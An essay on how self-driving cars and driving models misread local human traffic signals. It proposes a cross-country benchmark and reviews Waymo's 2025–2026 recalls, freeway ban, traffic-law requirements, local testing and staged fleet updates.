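Researchers have shown that models miss gestures and respond poorly to gestures they recognise. There is much less evidence of models detecting a signal but giving it the meaning it has where they learned it. The clearest demonstration is still Lerer and Peysakhovich's, in which software agents did badly among others that drove on the opposite side, though only on a simulated grid. Ma and colleagues found a similar error with written rules, where language models followed a rule from the wrong country without checking it against the scene.

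The same could easily happen with waves and flashes. A model trained only where nearly every flash means "you go" would probably interpret flashes that way abroad too, while one trained in dozens of countries might identify its location and interpret them correctly. None of the tests described here shows which happens.

### A benchmark for local meaning

A suitable benchmark would show the same signal in several countries, label it with its local meaning, and score how safe the model's action was. For the headlight flash, researchers could render the same bridge twice, once with British signs and number plates and once with Mexican ones, keeping the oncoming car and its flash identical and not naming the country. If drivers in the two countries use the flash differently but the model does the same thing in both versions, it isn't taking the place into account.

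When the model acts unsafely, the researchers could extend Kim and colleagues' method by rerunning the scene with more help each time.

| Help given to the model | What it suggests if the action becomes safe |
|---|---|
| "The other driver flashed their headlights" | The model had missed the signal |
| "Here, a flash means the driver is going first" | It had given the signal the wrong meaning |
| No help makes the action safe | Its choice of response is at fault |

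To test whether a model misreads signals because it applies the conventions of the country where it was trained, researchers could train copies of it in different countries. A copy trained in Britain should misread Mexican signals by applying British conventions, and a copy trained in Mexico should do the reverse in Britain, whereas random errors wouldn't follow this pattern.

The labels should come from local drivers and pedestrians, both those who send the signal and those who respond to it. Where they disagree, as Australian drivers do about flashes, the benchmark should record the share who gave each answer instead of picking the majority answer. The right action in those cases may be to wait for another clue. The benchmark should also include some signals that mean the same everywhere, to catch models that change their answer whenever the scenery looks foreign.

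Accuracy would be a misleading score because it counts all mistakes equally. Suppose 90 of 100 Mexican flashes mean "I am going" and 90 of 100 British ones mean "you go". A British-trained model that drives on after every Mexican flash and a Mexican-trained model that waits after every British flash are each right ten times. If the penalty is 10,000 for going wrongly and 1 for waiting needlessly, as in the earlier example of the decision rule, the first model's penalties total 900,000 and the second's total 90.

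With those penalties, a model that always waited would score almost perfectly without reading any signals. The benchmark would therefore have to report delay separately and compare every model with one that always waits.

It would also need many different signals, not just many pictures of a few. Kim and colleagues note that their 4,800 items contain only 48 independent decisions about the right response, because each decision applies to 100 photographs. Twelve signals in six countries would give 72 local meanings. More clips of each would test whether a model handles rain, glare and different hands, but not whether it recognizes more conventions.

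Finally, the other road users in a benchmark should react to the vehicle being tested. A vehicle that creeps forward after an unclear headlight flash may learn what the driver meant from how the oncoming car moves next, and a benchmark built from recorded clips would not score what it learned this way.

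## Misread signals on public roads and what they imply for deployment

A police officer's hand signals override the traffic lights, and a driver who misreads them can hit someone who is following them. In autumn 2026, Waymo had to correct its cars' behaviour at junctions where officers were directing traffic, and California barred the cars from its freeways. Several other incidents reported at the same time involved cones, closure signs and school buses. These have a fixed meaning in law, so we learn less from those incidents about unspoken signals.

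### An officer hidden from view

On November 19, 2026, Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one about junctions where a person directs traffic. According to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026), a Waymo had followed an officer's directions, and a collision occurred after something briefly hid the officer. Waymo had already finished updating the software on November 6. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) describes the fault as a failure to stay stopped for police hand signals.

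The car therefore seems to have read the signal correctly and then lost track of it. When a bus passes in front of an officer, a human driver assumes she is still there. Software that gives too little weight to what its cameras recorded a few seconds earlier may go back to treating the place as an ordinary junction.

How long the car should remember an instruction depends on what the instruction was. Suppose an officer changes her signal every 30 seconds on average, and is equally likely to do so at any moment. If a lorry hides her for four seconds, there is a 12% chance that she changes it while hidden. If she had told the car to stop, it should stay where it is, because waiting delays it by only a few seconds. If she had waved it on, a car that hasn't yet entered the junction should wait until it sees her again, because 12% is far above the one-in-10,000 risk that the earlier decision rule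 allowed. A car already halfway across should usually clear the junction.

A car can't obey a hidden officer forever, since she may have left. But after a minute there is still a 14% chance that she hasn't changed her signal, so elapsed time is weak evidence that the car may go. The car needs to see her walk away, see other drivers obeying the lights again, or ask a remote assistant.

Reports differ on how many vehicles the recalls covered. Rivers gives 4,488 for each recall, apparently the whole fleet, across both fifth- and sixth-generation systems. The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis* mentions a report that gave 3,871. An earlier recall, described in *Software may allow vehicle to enter and drive in freeway construction zones* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles, all with fifth-generation systems, so the smaller figure was probably carried over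 from there by mistake.

A crash in Austin in May 2026 resembles the one behind the recall, though nothing links the two. Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026) reproduces Waymo's account, in which a driverless Waymo stopped at a junction where police were directing traffic, waited for the cross traffic to clear, and drove in. An officer had directed another car to enter from the side. The Waymo slowed to yield, but the cars collided. The report gives the Waymo's speed as 8 mph. Nobody reported an injury, and both cars needed towing.

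Waymo's account doesn't mention anything blocking the car's view of the officers, or any signal from them to the car. The officer was signaling to the other driver, and the car had to infer from this that it should wait. This is the reverse of the problem with external displays, where a pedestrian may think a light meant for someone else is meant for her.

A car that correctly recognises what a traffic officer requires still has to work out what to do next. In San Francisco in November 2024, a Waymo recognised that it had to stop for an officer standing in the crosswalk, according to another crash report on Platform Aeronaut. It then reversed about one car length while the light was still red, and it and a pickup truck collided.

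### The traffic break on Interstate 280

In a traffic break, one or more California Highway Patrol cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes of a freeway so that nobody can pass. This gives crews time to clear debris or deal with a crash ahead. After moving to California, Hogan didn't know what a traffic break was and was confused on first seeing one. But the sight of police cars swerving with their lights on was reason enough to slow down and stay behind them.

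According to Maxwell (2026), in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF*, the Waymo that tried to get past a traffic break on Interstate 280 had its turn signal on at one point. Rivers adds that it briefly drove onto the shoulder. The Highway Patrol told reporters that it had no contact with Waymo before or afterwards, so the officers who blocked the car had to improvise, as Potter describes. Potter dates the incident to November 6, while Rivers's account implies November 10, the day a local television station shared the video.

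The car must have detected the patrol cars, since it hesitated near them and didn't hit them. It probably treated them as slow traffic that it could overtake, which would mean it misread the signal rather than missed it. A traffic break is the closest of these cases to the headlight flash at the bridge, because drivers from elsewhere may not know this local practice.

Hogan's experience suggests that a driver who doesn't know the practice can still respond safely by combining general knowledge about police cars with some caution. For police signals, this favours general models and the cautious view over local recordings, but the same does not hold for a headlight flash at the one-lane bridge.

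California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways in mid-November. According to Rivers, its spokesman called the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" because they had repeatedly entered active construction zones. The Machine Record reports that the department also cited the traffic break and three cars that drove into construction zones near Burlingame. Waymo then suspended freeway rides across the country. The ban was therefore mainly a response to cars entering construction zones, and would be poor evidence that robotaxis can't read people.

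### Closed lanes and school buses

Transport Topics' *Waymo Recalls Robotaxis Over Driving Through Work Zones* describes 13 times that Waymo cars entered freeway construction zones in April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs. In San Francisco, seven drove between cones into lanes where people were working. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), the software either failed to recognise the construction zone or put too much priority on avoiding other hazards. The first cause fits the Phoenix entries, and the second fits those in San Francisco.

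Waymo began updating the software on June 16, but Rivers reports eight more entries into closed lanes between October 1 and November 6. Another update on November 6 was meant to reduce the cars' exposure to closed lanes. *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026) reports that three cars drove into coned-off lanes three days later. None of the autumn entries led to a collision or an injury.

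School buses are a similar case. All 50 states have laws on stopping for them, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, so a bus's red lights and stop arm are formal signals whose meaning a vehicle can look up. In the first incident NHTSA investigated, a Waymo came out of a side street and passed in front of a stopped bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out.

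In the cases behind the December 2025 recall, however, the cars stopped or began to stop for the bus, then moved off too early. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) mentions that Waymo had designed its software to avoid holding up public buses and school buses, which may be why the cars moved off. If so, a courtesy the developers built into the software conflicted with the law.

The table classifies the main cases. The last column is partly inference.

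| Case | Kind of signal | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|
| Officer hidden at a junction | Human direction | Understood, then lost |
| Police-directed junction in Austin | Human direction | Unclear |
| Traffic break on Interstate 280 | Human direction, given with patrol cars | Misunderstood |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | Formal sign | Missed |
| Cones in San Francisco | Formal sign | Unsafe response |
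| Stopped school buses | Formal signal | Usually understood, but the car left too early |

All of these incidents happened in the United States to cars an American company had developed there, so they don't show that a vehicle trained in one country fails in another. The cases of human direction are also too few to show which kind of failure is most common, and they became known because of a crash or because somebody was filming.

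### Waymo's overall crash record

Rivers cites Waymo's figure that its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. In Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025), Waymo's chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, says its cars have injury crashes involving pedestrians at one-twelfth the human rate. In January 2026, a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, and NHTSA and the NTSB are investigating. That one crash hardly changes an average over more than 217 million miles.

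A company's cars can have a good average safety record and still read rare signals poorly. As an invented example, suppose a car meets an officer directing traffic once every 10,000 miles and misreads the signals in 5% of these encounters, and that 1% of the misreadings injure somebody. Over 217 million miles there would be about 21,700 encounters, 1,085 misreadings and 11 injury crashes, or one every 20 million miles. The company could still have far fewer injuries than human drivers.

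Waymo can fairly argue that taking its cars off the road because of these incidents would probably lead to more injuries if people drove the same trips. But the record can't show how the cars would behave on a freeway where workers stand behind a row of cones, because the average includes so little driving of that kind. The record also comes from American roads. In London or Tokyo, the cars would meet different signals, and human drivers may crash at different rates.

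### What the law requires

American regulators mostly respond to misread signals after the event. NHTSA receives crash reports and recall filings, and can investigate whether a fix worked. Maxwell summarises the powers California added, which took effect on July 1, 2026. Police officers can issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer when a driverless car breaks traffic law, for example by entering an emergency scene. The manufacturer must report the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thinks the car's behaviour was dangerous and asks for priority review.

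The rules also cover communication during an incident. Companies must staff an emergency line so that first responders can reach a remote operator within 30 seconds. Local officials can order a company to clear its vehicles from an area within two minutes. The DMV can limit a fleet's size, speed, service area and operating conditions.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a self-driving vehicle to travel legally, with an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic offence. Drivers commit an offence if they ignore a police officer directing traffic, so the vehicle has to be able to obey hand signals. The Act also calls for safety principles that aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers. Such drivers remember an officer who disappears behind a bus, so a vehicle with the fault in Waymo's recall would fall short of that standard.

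The EU has common rules for approving driverless vehicles, but each country sets its own traffic law. In Germany, where Waymo plans to operate in Munich, police officers' instructions take precedence over signs and lights, and driverless vehicles must follow traffic law by themselves. Japanese law also requires drivers to obey police hand signals. Since 2023, running a driverless service in Japan has required a designated supervisor, either on board or remote, and a permit from the prefecture's public safety commission.

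These rules concern people with legal authority. A car can break the law by ignoring an officer, but not usually by misreading a headlight flash or a pedestrian's nod. A company could therefore satisfy all these rules without learning the informal signals that vary most between places.

### Trials with local officers and pedestrians

*Waymo's robotaxis pass the first responder test* (Hawkins, 2024) reported in December 2024 that TÜV SÜD had favourably reviewed how Waymo's cars respond to traffic police. Less than two years later, Waymo recalled its whole fleet over hand signals. The review could still have been right, because a car can recognise a clear signal from a visible officer but fail when a lorry drives between them.

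Before starting service in a new city, a company should therefore test how its vehicles handle interruptions as well as signals. Local officers could direct traffic on a closed road in their usual way while a van blocks the vehicle's view of them for two, five or ten seconds. They could wave on a car in another lane, hand over to a colleague, or send the vehicle along a road it isn't supposed to use. Hogan asks what a robotaxi should do if somebody who isn't an officer waves it through a red light. The test should include this too, with a civilian volunteer in ordinary clothes and a road worker in a reflective jacket.

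The number of different officers matters more than the number of trials. If a car makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials, the company can be 95% confident that its error rate is below 1%. But if the trials come from 20 officers who each give 15 signals, and each officer has a consistent style that differs from the others', the test is closer to 20 observations than to 300. The car could pass even if it misreads the style of up to 14% of the city's officers. With 60 officers giving five signals each, that limit would fall to about 5%.

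Signals from pedestrians and ordinary drivers are harder to test, because people who know they are in an experiment may exaggerate their gestures. It would be better to let local professionals drive the cars while the software records what it would have done. Reviewers could then examine every encounter in which the software would have moved and the driver waited. Waymo's months of manual driving in London and Tokyo could supply such comparisons. The driver isn't always right, but a local reviewer could watch the recording and say what the other person meant.

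A few weeks of tests with police officers cost little compared with mapping a city, and can run during the mapping. A company may object that waiting for its cars to meet every unusual signal could take years, and that people would die in ordinary crashes in the meantime. That is a good argument against demanding near-perfect scores on every rare gesture, but a weaker one against these short tests.

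### Reporting misreadings that don't end in a crash

Waymo reported the Austin crash to NHTSA because a vehicle had to be towed. The traffic break caused no crash, and the public learned about it from a passenger's video. If regulators hear mainly about collisions, they will miss most misread signals, including those where the other driver braked in time.

California's notices fill part of the gap, but only when an officer sees the mistake and writes it up. Potter mentions no citation for the traffic break. An officer is also unlikely to see a robotaxi misread a wave on a side street.

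A useful report would record who gave the signal, whether the software detected it, how the software interpreted it, what the car did, and whether anything blocked the car's view. The company already needs these facts to repair the fault. With the same facts, a regulator could tell a missed signal from a misunderstood one, and researchers could compare cities. The public version of the Austin report has the date and streets blacked out, so an outside researcher would have trouble connecting the crash to local habits.

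Judging companies only by how many misreadings they report would penalise those that look hardest for their own mistakes. A company that reported 50 misreadings in 10,000 encounters with officers (0.5%) would be doing better than one that reported 10 in 500 (2%). Regulators would also need the number of encounters and some way to check it, such as having an outside reviewer examine a random sample of recordings.

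### Staged expansion and fleet-wide updates

Waymo plans to grow from about 4,000 cars to 20,000 in 14 months, according to Maxwell. Fox News reports that the company was preparing for service in more than 20 additional cities in 2026. Its cars entered closed freeway lanes 11 times in the 40 days from October 1 to November 9. At the same rate per car, a fleet of 20,000 would do so about 49 times in 40 days, or more than once a day. The rate per car would have to fall by nearly four-fifths to keep the number of incidents from rising.

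A company can expand in stages of difficulty as well as size. It could begin in a new city without freeways, or stay away from stadiums on match days, when police often direct traffic by hand. Similarly, the Austin school district asked Waymo to stop operating near schools while children arrived and left. Such limits make the service less useful, and a car that avoids officers won't learn to read their signals. Cars with a human at the wheel could keep recording those encounters until the company is ready for its driverless cars to handle them.

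One software correction can reach every car, which is a major advantage over human drivers. Waymo updated its whole fleet to handle hand signals before it filed the recall, and nobody could retrain thousands of people so quickly. But if a correction doesn't work, it fails across the whole fleet. Austin's schools reported five more bus incidents in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated its software. A year later NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 cars because most of the reported incidents had happened after the fix, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*.

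A company can't tell from a few days without an incident that an update has worked. Before the November 6 update, Waymo's cars were entering closed lanes about once every four and a half days. If the update had changed nothing, there would have been a 52% chance of three days without an incident and a 5% chance of two weeks without one. Known collisions involving hand signals are much rarer, so even several months without one would prove little, and the company has to rely on staged tests and simulation.

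Engineers often release an update to a small part of a fleet first to limit any harm it does, but this also makes evidence slower to gather. With a tenth of the cars, it takes 20 weeks instead of two. For a fault that could kill a road worker, it may be better to take the cars off freeways until tests show that the fix works, as Waymo eventually did.

Updates carry an extra risk once a fleet works in several countries. If engineers respond to a crash in Texas by changing how the cars react to officers, they could also change how the cars react in Tokyo, where the old behaviour may have been right. A sensible precaution is to keep recordings of difficult encounters from every city and rerun them all before each release. The company would then find out before local people did if a fix for one place had broken something in another.

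### Who should adapt

Police forces have begun to adapt to the cars. Hoodline's *Atlanta cops get six page playbook for reining in Waymo robotaxis* (2026) describes an order in force for Atlanta's officers since May 2025. It explains that a Waymo should pull over when it detects flashing emergency lights, then unlock its doors and lower its windows so that an officer can talk to a company representative. Officers can also call a hotline. Waymo says that first responders had to switch off two cars and move them by hand during the San Francisco power cut.

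Some of this is reasonable. Fire crews already learn how to cut open different makes of car, and a planned road closure is easier to send to a fleet as data than to show to each vehicle with cones. California's power to clear an area within two minutes suits a large fire. But none of these measures replaces an officer's raised hand, because a company has 30 seconds to answer an officer's call, and a car travelling at 50 km/h covers more than 400 metres in that time.

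The burden on people also grows with every company that enters a city. An officer standing in London traffic might have to remember a different procedure for Waymo, Wayve and the next company to arrive. Regulators could require a shared procedure and telephone number, which would be much easier to arrange before the fleets are large.

Pedestrians and other drivers have a stronger claim than police to keep their habits when robotaxis arrive. They get no briefing, many are children or visitors, and most never chose to share the road with robotaxis. They will adapt anyway, and some pedestrians already step out in front of a car that always stops. A city might reasonably ask its police to learn a telephone number, but it would be asking much more of its residents if they had to stop waving each other through because a new fleet can't tell what a wave means.
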